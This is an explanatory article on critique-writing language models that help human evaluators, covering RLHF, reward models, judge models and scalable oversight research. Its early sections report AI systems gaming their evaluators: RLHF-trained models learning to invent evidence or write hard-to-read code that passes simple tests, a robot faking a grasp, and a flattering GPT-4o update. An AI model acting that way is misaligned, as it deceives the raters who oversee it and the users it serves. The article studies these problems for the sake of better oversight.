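# Critique-writing language models that assist human evaluators

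## Why human evaluators need help, and the idea of a model that points out flaws

A critique-writing language model, or critic, reads a question and an answer to it, then explains in ordinary language what is wrong with the answer so that a person can judge it better. Companies train their language models on large numbers of human judgments, so a model can learn to repeat flaws that the judges overlook. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to find flaws in short summaries. Much of the later work on critics builds on this project.

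The example passage is a story told by a king's subject. The king is quiet, never seems to give orders and does every job himself. In the last lines the narrator thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", which reveals that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarize the story's setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, a good and active king, and a child narrator who has always wondered why the king is so different. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

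This flaw is an omission, and it is easy to miss because the summary is fluent and fits the opening of the story well enough. A person who skimmed the passage or had never heard of Minecraft would probably approve the summary.

The base task is the task whose answers somebody has to judge. Here it is summarizing the passage, but it could also be writing a program or proving a theorem. The rater is the person who judges the answers, often a paid contractor, and many papers use the term "labeler" instead. The remark about the video game is a critique, a natural-language statement of a flaw in an answer, and the critic is the model that writes it.

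### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes raters important because it trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In an early version from researchers at OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind, contractors compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot rather than text. Their instructions, reprinted in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), were to pick the clip in which "better things happen". Around 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A backflip suits the method because people recognize one at once but have trouble specifying it in code.

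Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad range of written instructions. Forty contractors they hired first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' preferences by giving each answer a score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher. The researchers used a reward model because this last step needs far more ratings than people could supply. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

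Suppose a model trained this way writes two summaries of the story about the king. One is the polished paragraph about a medieval kingdom. The other is clumsier but says that the story takes place in Minecraft. A hurried rater skips some lines of the story and prefers the first summary. Only the preference is recorded, not the skipped lines, so the reward model learns that the polished kind of summary is better. One such mistake has little effect among thousands of other comparisons, but when most raters make mistakes in the same direction, the reward model can't distinguish those mistakes from what people want.

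### Answers that look right

The problem had already appeared in earlier work with robots. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators, who saw a flat video image, approved. OpenAI reports that the researchers solved this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could estimate depth. This gave the evaluators a better view without changing the learning method.

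The best measurement for language models comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The study used two models of about seven billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which version they were seeing, and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. On the reading questions, with a reward model trained on a widely used public collection of human preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approved, rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

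The question-answering model became convincing by learning to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write partly incorrect code that was harder to read and still passed the simple tests its judges tended to try. Wen and colleagues used an ordinary training procedure and had not asked for any of this behavior. For programs, however, the reward was based on passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for human judgment, which makes that half of the experiment a little less natural.

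The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may be different with today's systems or with raters who have more time. But large-scale rating does happen under time pressure. Wen and colleagues note that the alternative, panels of experts without a time limit, is too expensive for training.

A related problem arose in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The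 clicks probably reflected quite well what users liked in the moment, but that turned out to be a poor guide to which answers were good. This problem did not involve raters overlooking factual errors.

RLHF is still widely used, and it still has known weaknesses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters preferring fluent but wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and it recommends fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. Both get harder to supply as answers get longer and more technical.

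### Scalable oversight

The general problem is called scalable oversight, a term from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines it as the problem of supervising AI systems reliably when they may be more capable than their evaluators. In practice, the term covers any method for supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge unaided, and most of these methods use other models to help.

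Three proposals from 2018 shaped the field. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and uses the combined result to train the model further. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate the next model on a harder one.

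These papers already propose the idea of a critic. Irving and colleagues imagined a system that both gives answers and points out flaws in answers, and they recognized that the alleged flaws might themselves be flawed, which someone would also have to point out. Leike and colleagues gave the example of one agent that writes a research paper and another that reviews it for the user.

A critic in the sense of the 2022 work is about the simplest design of this kind, with no opponent and no tree of subquestions. The rater sees the answer and one or more critiques of it, then decides. In the case of the king, the rater learns from the critique what to look for and can check the answer by glancing at the last lines of the story. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) presented critiques as one of several kinds of assistance, alongside chapter summaries for people judging a summary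 of a whole book and a web-browsing model that supplies quotations for people checking facts. It also conceded that an assistant with subtle biases or inconsistencies could pass them on to the evaluation, and even amplify them.

All of these methods assume that a person can judge the help more easily than the original answer. That holds for the Minecraft remark, but it is much less obvious for a complaint that an experiment is irrelevant to the conclusion drawn from it, because experts may disagree about the complaint as much as about the conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats whether the assumption holds as an open question for research tasks without clear right answers. According to Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who helped develop both debate and amplification, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives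 no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under human control.

### Verdicts without reasons

A critic describes what is wrong with an answer, unlike reward models and discriminators, which also assess answers. Given the summary about the medieval kingdom, a reward model returns a number, perhaps a low one, and a discriminator returns a yes or no on whether the summary is flawed. Neither output mentions Minecraft, as the critique does. Saunders and colleagues call an answer critiqueable if it contains a flaw worth pointing out, which is what their discriminator predicts. They call a critique helpful if it points out a real shortcoming of the answer. In the example, the summary is critiqueable and the critique is helpful.

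The example ends with a refinement, a new version of the answer based on the critique. It still mentions the medieval kingdom but adds that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

The same language model can do all these jobs, so it could mark the summary as flawed and then fail to identify the flaw when asked for a critique.

### From summaries to proofs and papers

In the June 2022 experiments, raters who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than raters who worked alone. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that when a summary's human author had planted a flaw to mislead, critiques raised the share of raters who found it from 27% to 45%. OpenAI acknowledged the main limitation, which is that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. The experiment therefore showed that assistance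 can work on a task where raters hardly need it.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder base task, computer code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", which is direct evidence that missed flaws had been getting into a deployed product's training data.

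Critic models then spread quickly. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that lists the problems in a mathematical proof, along with a second check on whether those problems exist. In December, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model trained to review code was checking every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that by October it was checking more than 100,000 external changes a day. The paper concludes, in hindsight, that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical deployment. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) then described the use of a critic on scientific papers, in which Google's system reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts that researchers were about to submit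 to two computer science conferences.

By November 2026, researchers were testing such reviewers against each other. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, which were all omissions Litvak had created by deleting information. The missing Minecraft is also an omission, though one far easier to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared twelve systems on astrophysics and machine learning papers. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they detected.

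The reader of the critique also changed over these four years. In 2022 and 2024 it was a paid rater whose judgments could serve as training data. The code reviewer's critiques go to programmers and those from Google's system go to authors, who know their own work and can ignore a bad comment. At DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues replaced human annotation of proofs with an automatic pipeline in the last two rounds of training. Success in one of these settings is therefore only weak evidence about the others.

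The kingdom example doesn't settle whether critics solve the raters' problem. Raters have limited time, so it matters how useful critiques differ from nitpicks and made-up flaws, and whether checking a critique takes less work than checking the answer. It also matters how developers train critics, and whether critiques help people judge more accurately or just lead them to complain more. Larger models write answers that are harder to fault, so critics' usefulness also depends on whether these models get better at criticism fast enough to keep up, and whether they state the flaws they can detect. Developers also need a way to score critics on code, proofs or papers for which nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

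## What a critique contains and when it counts as helpful

The critique of the Minecraft summary is one short sentence and omits a lot. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic partly on critiques by paid annotators, one of which is more detailed. Someone asked how to make modeling clay from cornstarch and baking soda, and the answer listed cornstarch, "baking power" and water. The annotator objected that one ingredient is wrong, because the answer probably means baking powder and the recipe needs baking soda.

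This critique contains a claim (an ingredient is wrong), a location in the answer (the words "baking power"), a reason (the question specifies baking soda) and a correction. It lacks only the severity, which is how much the flaw damages the answer. The damage is probably large, since the recipe has three ingredients.

Each part of a critique can be wrong independently of the others. The error list in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) covers critiques that flag a sentence that has no flaw, put a real flaw in the wrong category, misjudge its severity, describe it inaccurately or propose a fix that causes new problems. The list also includes suggestions that are reasonable but wouldn't necessarily improve the answer.

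What a critique needs to contain depends on who will read it. A rater scoring the clay recipe can manage without a correction, but an author revising a paper wants one, so guidelines for reviewing scientific papers ask for more. The checklist in *ReviewMap* (2026) asks reviewers to tie every weakness to a specific section, table, equation or claim. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gives each comment separate ratings for how clearly it identifies the problem and whether the paper's authors would know how to fix it.

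*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest definition. It defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", such as a counterexample, that lets somebody check the claim against a short excerpt of the answer. It also allows claims that the question is defective or that the answer is too obscure to check.

### The 2022 instructions

Saunders and colleagues gave raters a passage, several questions about it and several model-written answers to each question. The raters scored every answer from 1 to 7 and listed its flaws, roughly from most to least important. Each critique had to address only one issue, because it is hard to give a single verdict on a critique that combines a real omission with an error that isn't there. It also had to be specific, and the instructions gave "This answer could be better" as an example of what to avoid.

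Raters then chose one of four severity levels: minor, medium, major or critical. Each level was supposed to be about twice as severe as the one before, so a critical flaw is about eight times as bad as a minor one. For summaries they also chose a category:

- Coverage: the summary leaves out relevant information from the passage.
- Accuracy: it gives incorrect information.
- Coherence: it is poorly written, confusing or nonsensical.
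- Other: everything else.

The missing video game is a coverage flaw. Other cases are less clear, and the labels in the published samples are sometimes inconsistent. One summary, about the authorities in Azerbaijan, contains a deliberate error that gives the interior ministry power over judges. The person who planted it called it minor, but a rater who found it called it major, which is four times as severe on this scale. Complaints about irrelevant material are labeled as coherence flaws in some samples and as a coverage flaw in another.

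Graders seem to need more than a list of severity levels to agree on how serious a problem is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes of medical consultations and had pairs of models grade how important various details were. Without a written rubric, two frontier models agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric, kappa was 0.662. The two runs used different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference.

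### True, helpful, severe and complete

A critique can be true without being helpful, and helpful without being severe. A whole list of true and helpful critiques can still miss the worst flaw in the answer. One of the random samples that Saunders and colleagues published illustrates most of this. The answer summarizes why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, called for a more limited view of human rights, and it calls property rights and religious freedom "foremost principals". The study's largest model wrote these critiques of its own answer:

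| Critique | Model's helpfulness score | Rater's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "principals" should be "principles" | 0.704 | helpful |
| "principals" - add a "l" | 0.127 | not helpful |
| "principals" - add an "a" | 0.151 | not helpful |
| "principals" should be "principles". | 0.730 | helpful |
| "principals" - change to "principles" | 0.584 | helpful |

The score is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a rater is to call the critique helpful. All five critiques concern the same spelling mistake. Two identify the misspelled word but propose a nonsensical correction. The other three are true, and the rater accepted them all, although the mistake hardly damages the summary. The set is poor because it covers only this mistake and doesn't address whether the summary explains Pompeo's reasons.

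A critique counts as "helpful" if it points out a real shortcoming of any size, so the label includes nitpicks, which are true complaints too small to matter. Saunders and colleagues sometimes asked raters to mark critiques as "clearly helpful" to separate the useful ones from the nitpicks.

A fabricated flaw is worse because the answer doesn't have the problem. According to one answer about a tense conversation between a couple, the man wants to "oil up the conversation". One critique was that the story never mentions this. The model gave the critique a score of 0.886, but the rater rejected it, presumably because the detail is in the story. Another critique was that nothing in the story suggests the woman is holding onto anger, and the rater accepted it. The two critiques have the same form and similar scores, so a reader has to check the story to tell which is right.

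McAleese and colleagues describe two critiques of a buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains two minor quibbles and no mistakes. The first is surely more useful to a rater who can recognize the false claim, and possibly less useful to one who can't. The researchers had raters assess such qualities separately, using seven-point questions on whether the critique pointed out a particular known bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained a "fake problem". Raters also judged its concision and overall quality.

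Completeness is a property of the whole set of critiques, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. In the 2022 data, an answer counted as free of flaws if the rater wrote no critique of it. A rater who overlooked Minecraft and found nothing else to criticize would have recorded the medieval-kingdom summary as perfect. Marro and colleagues are more careful, treating an answer without a confirmed critique as one that may still have flaws the available critics did not establish.

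Some of the 2022 verdicts are hard to defend. "The answer could give more detail", written about a summary of an article on Juneteenth, the holiday marking the end of slavery in the United States, counted as helpful. The instructions were meant to prevent such vagueness, and the scoring guide in *ActReview* (2026) penalizes suggestions that only say "add more details". A far more informative critique of the same summary, that it should explain why a phrase in a White House message had offended people, received the same verdict. In another sample, about a story set in a world with an eighth day of the week, the rater accepted the critique that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" but rejected the one that it "should mention the Transitioners". Perhaps the rater thought "should" was too strong, but the inconsistency looks more like noise.

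### Refinements, corroborations and quotations

Unlike a refinement, which replaces the answer, a critique leaves it unchanged. One summary of an article on a cricket tournament left out the winners, and the critique was that it should mention them. The critique didn't name the winners, but the refinement added that Sri Lanka won. The model produced the same refinement when asked to improve the summary without a critique. A reader who saw only the refined summary would have to compare it with the original to find what had been missing.

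A good critique can also lead to a bad refinement. One summary described a dispute involving the mayor of Washington, DC, and the critique correctly noted that President Trump's views were missing. The refinement added some of his views, but it also attributed to him the complaint that the mayor was trying to appease white liberals, which the original summary had attributed to the local chapter of Black Lives Matter. The rater still ranked the refinement above the original.

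Separating the critique from the revision lets people and models divide the work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-captioning project in which a model drafts a caption, a trained person critiques it, and the model uses the critique to rewrite the caption. The researchers keep the draft, the critique and the final caption as separate training data.

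Saunders and colleagues call an explanation of why an answer is right a "corroboration". They collected some, but found them less important for summaries, which are fairly self-explanatory, than they would be for something like a mathematical result.

A quotation from the passage can support a critique or a corroboration, but it contains no claim about the answer. The researchers trained one version of their model to attach quotations to its critiques, with buttons that took raters to the quoted text. This saved raters a little under a minute and had no effect on the number of flaws they found. Highlighting the longest stretches of wording shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

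### Flaws with no place in the answer

An omission can't be highlighted in the answer because the missing words aren't there. When Saunders and colleagues collected highlights along with critiques, they required raters to mark accuracy and coherence flaws in the answer and coverage flaws in the passage. For the story about the king, the highlight would be the last lines of the passage. Marking the passage is less convenient for critics that attach each comment to a quote from the answer, as CriticGPT does with code.

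Models also have trouble noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, and asked models to score both notes under eight different judging setups. When the error was an added or altered fact, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the setup. When the error was a missing fact, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check.

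Fox and colleagues found that the model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in simpler texts. Models did much better there when a placeholder marked each gap, but real answers have no such markers. The weakness may be peculiar to models, since physicians in a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

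Most of the critiques the 2022 models wrote were about coverage. A summary leaves out nearly everything, so it is easy to name something missing but much harder to say whether the summary should have included it. Fox and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with medical notes, because a concise note can legitimately leave out facts that their benchmark counts as missing.

### Critiques of good answers

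Saunders and colleagues' critic always produced a critique, even of a perfect answer. One question was about the three ways to accompany Johann Sebastian Bach's motets, and the answer listed all three in one clear sentence. The model wrote three critiques of this answer, and the rater rejected them all. One was that the answer should explain what "a cappella" means, which is a nitpick. Another was that the answer could be a complete sentence, which it already was. The third was that the answer "could be clearer in its pronoun use", although it contained no pronouns.

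The researchers addressed this by using other outputs of the same model as filters. The critiqueability score can determine whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score can determine whether to show it. These filters would have worked fairly well for the Bach answer. The model gave the answer a 0.178 chance of having a flaw, and the two fabricated complaints scored below 0.04 for helpfulness, but the remark about "a cappella" scored 0.505.

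Wang and colleagues use "critique" more broadly than it was used in 2022, when it meant a flaw. They count a suggestion for improving a largely accurate answer as a valid critique, and feedback on a correct answer earns their top mark only if it confirms that the answer is correct.

A persuasive objection to a correct answer is more dangerous than an obviously forced one. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example in which one model correctly answered 17 to a problem about counting circles. A second model reviewed the solution and objected that it had counted too many circles, citing the nine-point circle, a real result about triangles. The first model then changed its answer to 7.

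This critique makes a claim, identifies where it applies and gives a reason, but it is wrong. The paper's example was chosen as a clear illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

### Matters of taste

Further checking can't always settle whether a critique is right. A summary of the history of St Mark's Church in Dundela, Northern Ireland, ends with sentences about the church bells. The model wrote eight critiques, most of them about the bells or the amount of detail, and the rater accepted seven, though a reader interested in churches might well want to know about the bells. In another sample, a short summary of the classical scholar Noël Oakeshott's family gives the number of children, and the rater accepted every critique that asked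 for their names. Both verdicts are reasonable, but they depend on how much detail a person likes in a summary.

Saunders and colleagues note that when raters' preferences differ like this, every answer may draw criticism from someone. They also see an advantage for critics here, because each rater could pick out the critiques that matter to them without having to find all the flaws first.

Raters agreed on about 75% of comparisons between critiques, compared with the 50% or so expected by chance. They agreed no more often than on comparisons between answers, which is some evidence against critiques being easier to judge. But two raters can accept that both critiques are true and still disagree about which flaw matters more. McAleese and colleagues' results with code are consistent with this explanation. Their raters agreed more about whether a critique had caught a specified bug than about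 whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, though much less when they had a description of a known bug to refer to.

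## How a critique differs from a score

In another sample that Saunders and colleagues published, the question is what measures against the coronavirus a news article reports. The seven-sentence answer mentions a Los Angeles convention center that was becoming a field hospital and a Navy medical ship that had taken in three patients. It ends with a rise in hate crimes against Asians, which isn't a measure against the virus. The table shows how four kinds of model could assess this answer. The probability and the critique are real outputs from the 2022 study, and the other two entries are illustrations.

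| Kind of model | Output |
|---|---|
| Reward model | −0.8 |
| Discriminator | 0.878 probability that the answer has a flaw |
| Model used as a judge | "2 out of 5. The answer covers the main measures but ends with something irrelevant." |
| Critic | "The last sentence is irrelevant." |

A judge model is a language model instructed to grade answers and explain the grade. Its output can combine a score or a preference between two answers with an explanation and suggestions for improvement, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) points out. This overlaps with a critic's output, but a critic leaves the verdict to the rater.

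### What the numbers mean

The discriminator's number is the critiqueability score. The model reads the passage, the question, the answer and a line asking whether there are any critiques of the answer. Saunders and colleagues didn't let it simply reply "Yes" or "No". They looked at the probability it gave to each word as the next one and calculated

critiqueability score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

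If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.2 and all other words the remaining 0.2, the score is 0.75. A score of 0.878 means the model gave a flaw about seven times the probability of no flaw. The helpfulness score uses the same formula.

A reward model's number is harder to interpret. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, describe the usual training method, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and minimizes

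−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer it, and adding 100 to every score would not change that prediction. The −0.8 in the table can therefore be judged only against another answer's score.

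### What each does better

A rater who sees 0.878 knows that something is probably wrong in the seven sentences but still has to find it. With the critique "The last sentence is irrelevant", the rater can check the claim in a few seconds, and a writer knows what to delete. The answer also says that the city was using the Navy ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots. Another of the model's critiques pointed out that the article doesn't claim this, and the rater accepted both critiques. This second flaw is arguably worse because it is a false statement rather than a digression, but a rater can't tell from the score that there are two flaws or that they differ.

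A written critique also preserves at least some of the reasons for a person's judgment. Saunders and colleagues observe that a person typically spends several minutes comparing two answers, yet the comparison yields only a single bit of information, which answer is better.

Scores have practical advantages, though. An ordinary reward model needs only one pass through the network to score an answer, while a critic has to generate its text piece by piece. Scores can also be sorted, so a developer who wants the best of 16 answers can take the one with the highest score, whereas 16 critiques have no obvious order. For this reason, McAleese and colleagues used scores even to choose among CriticGPT's candidate critiques, adding a reward model's score to a bonus for each passage the critique highlighted.

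Sorting answers by a discriminator's score works best when they all answer the same question, because the score also partly reflects how hard the question is. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues preferred to test their discriminators on answers to one question at a time.

A score can also reflect things that are hard to put into words. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat isn't a photo of a dog. Similarly, a discriminator may detect a flaw in an answer that no short critique would capture. But its score may also reflect something that isn't a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their discriminator may have learned that some contractors' summaries draw more criticism, and recognized those contractors by their writing style. This would make its predictions more accurate without identifying any flaw in the summary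 itself, and a reader couldn't detect this from the score alone.

### Reward models that write a critique first

In the 2022 format, the yes or no comes before the critique, so the critique can't influence the model's critiqueability score. When the researchers wanted a critique, they filled in the "Yes" themselves.

Ankner and colleagues' reward model first writes a critique of the answer, then produces a score based on the prompt, the answer and the critique. In one example, the answer recommends better preference data and better preference models as ways to improve reward models. The critique is that these suggestions are correct but the answer doesn't mention generating critiques out loud, and the model scores the answer 0.379.

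The researchers first trained the model to imitate critiques written by a much larger one, Llama-3.1-405B. They then replaced these with the smaller model's own critiques and trained the part that produces the score on those. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, accuracy rose by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. The gain was smaller when the researchers used the scores to choose the best of 16 answers. The chosen answers' win rate against another model's answers rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively.

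Writing the critique may not be what helped, because the new reward models also had more to learn from. The ordinary ones in the comparison learned from the larger model's preferences but never saw its critiques. However, the score clearly depends on the critique. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers trained the scoring part on the larger model's critiques and then had it score answers using the smaller model's critiques.

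*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gives similar evidence from reward models that received critiques written by other models. A small reward model was right on 54.5% of reasoning questions without critiques, 69.9% with critiques from a strong model (Command R+), and only 43.1% with critiques from a weak one (LLaMA2-7B-Chat). On safety questions, the strong model's critiques made almost no difference.

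A critique that helps a reward model score better may not be useful to a person. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies the critiques that such reward models write as mainly a by-product of scoring, because they aren't meant to tell anyone what to fix.

### Whether the reasons cause the verdict

A judge's explanation may be a made-up justification rather than an account of how it reached its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five open models of about seven to nine billion parameters. Most of their experiments used two summaries by the same language model, with the same content in different words. They labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then changed the labels but not the texts. A judge that relied on the texts should have ignored the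 labels.

The labels influenced the judges' verdicts. After a judge had given its verdict with the labels swapped, the researchers revealed the correct labels, and the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped, with 76% to 82% of verdicts still changing. Only 5% to 22% changed when the judge first had to write notes on each of the four criteria, with quotations and no verdict, and then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit.

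These models were small, and two equivalent summaries give little basis for preferring either one, so verdicts on ordinary answers may be more stable. Tapwal and colleagues also found that explanations changed considerably even when the verdict stayed the same, but this is weaker evidence, since a judge can make the same point in different words. The more useful result is probably that asking for reasons did little by itself to stabilize the verdict, while restricting the verdict to reasons already written made it stable.

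A verdict can also be right when the reasons given for it are bad. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists unreliable or invented reasons among the known weaknesses of model judges. Verifiers of mathematical proofs can likewise give the correct score but invent the issues behind it.

### The right answer for the wrong reasons

In February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University measured how common this is. In their paper, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they started with pairs of answers for which human experts had chosen the better answer and explained why. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, leaving out vague ones, and kept the cases with three to seven points. This gave them a checklist of the experts' reasons for each pair.

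Nineteen models then each listed their five main reasons and chose an answer. Another model matched these reasons one-to-one with the human points on the checklist, so that a single broad complaint couldn't count several times. A model's "rationale consistency" is the average share of the human points it found.

In one case, a user asked for ads of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, with the idea that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The human checklist had four points: response A never mentioned the name Tips, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while response B left out the idea of playing in advance. The expert preferred B, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose it. A test that looked only at the verdicts would have given both models full marks, but their critiques differed. The critique from o3-mini matched none of the four points. Its reasons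 included B's heading, "Under 100 Characters", and B's use of emoji. The critique from o3 matched three points: A was over the limit, A lacked the name and B lacked the phrase about playing in advance.

Across the whole collection, o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached only about 0.4.

The measure gives no credit for a valid flaw that the human expert overlooked, and a model with only five reasons has to predict which flaws the expert listed. A second expert wouldn't match the whole checklist either, so 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the reasons are wrong. The comparison between models seems more reliable, because two different matching models gave almost identical scores and the ranking stayed much the same on creative writing tasks with different annotators. The paper also calls the phenomenon "deceptive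 alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to hide other goals. The experiments don't show this, and superficial judging is enough to explain the results.

The training experiments are more worrying because they suggest that ordinary training makes the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a judge by rewarding only correct verdicts. For a second version, they multiplied this reward by a score for how well the reasons matched the checklist, so a wrong verdict received no reward and a correct one with bad reasons received little.

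| | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points found, main collection | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human points found, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Both versions of the model learned to pick the right answer about equally well during training. The one trained only on verdicts stopped checking details and fell back on remarks such as one response being "more detailed". The one trained on both verdicts and reasons did better on two difficult sets of questions. At 14 billion parameters, it averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the verdict-only version. Its reasons improved much less on creative writing, where it had no checklists to learn from.

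The researchers also tried rewarding the model only for its reasons. It then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. The model wrote its reasons first, so this result shows that reasons written before a verdict don't necessarily determine it.

*R-Align* (2026) later found the same problem, which it calls "spurious correctness". In its example, a judge cites superficial stylistic differences when the real difference between two answers is a calculation error. The paper's eight-billion-parameter judge, though trained to avoid this, still missed the decisive reasons behind 22% to 35% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark.

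*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why verdicts are a weak training signal for judges. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave, whereas a wrong method rarely produces the right answer to a hard mathematics problem. The researchers trained a second model on 12,000 human critiques to list the points a good critique should cover, and used it to check the judge's critiques on another 48,000 pairs of answers that had only verdicts. Rewarding one judge for covering these points lowered the share of its correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 26% to 17%. Other models also improved their answers more when they revised them using critiques from judges trained this way.

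The February method fared worse in their comparison, doing no better than a reward for verdicts alone. But it could use only a fifth of the data, because it needs human reasons for every example. *ReflectRM* (2026) instead has a model judge which of two critiques gives the more accurate and insightful analysis.

### Whether a good discriminator would be enough

Saunders and colleagues raise the objection that critiques may be pointless if a discriminator is accurate enough, and one of their experiments supports it. The task was to pick the honest answer from pairs in which the same contractor had answered a question once honestly and once in a deliberately misleading way. The critiqueability score did this better than a method in which the model wrote several critiques of each answer and the highest helpfulness score among them counted against the answer. Writing more critiques improved this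 method, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of the critiqueability score.

The critique method had a handicap because a nitpick can score high on helpfulness, and the researchers had no model to predict how serious a flaw was. The discriminator may also have had an advantage because it learned from people who were sometimes careless, and random mistakes average out with enough data. If most raters made the same mistakes, selecting answers by the discriminator's score would instead favor misleading ones.

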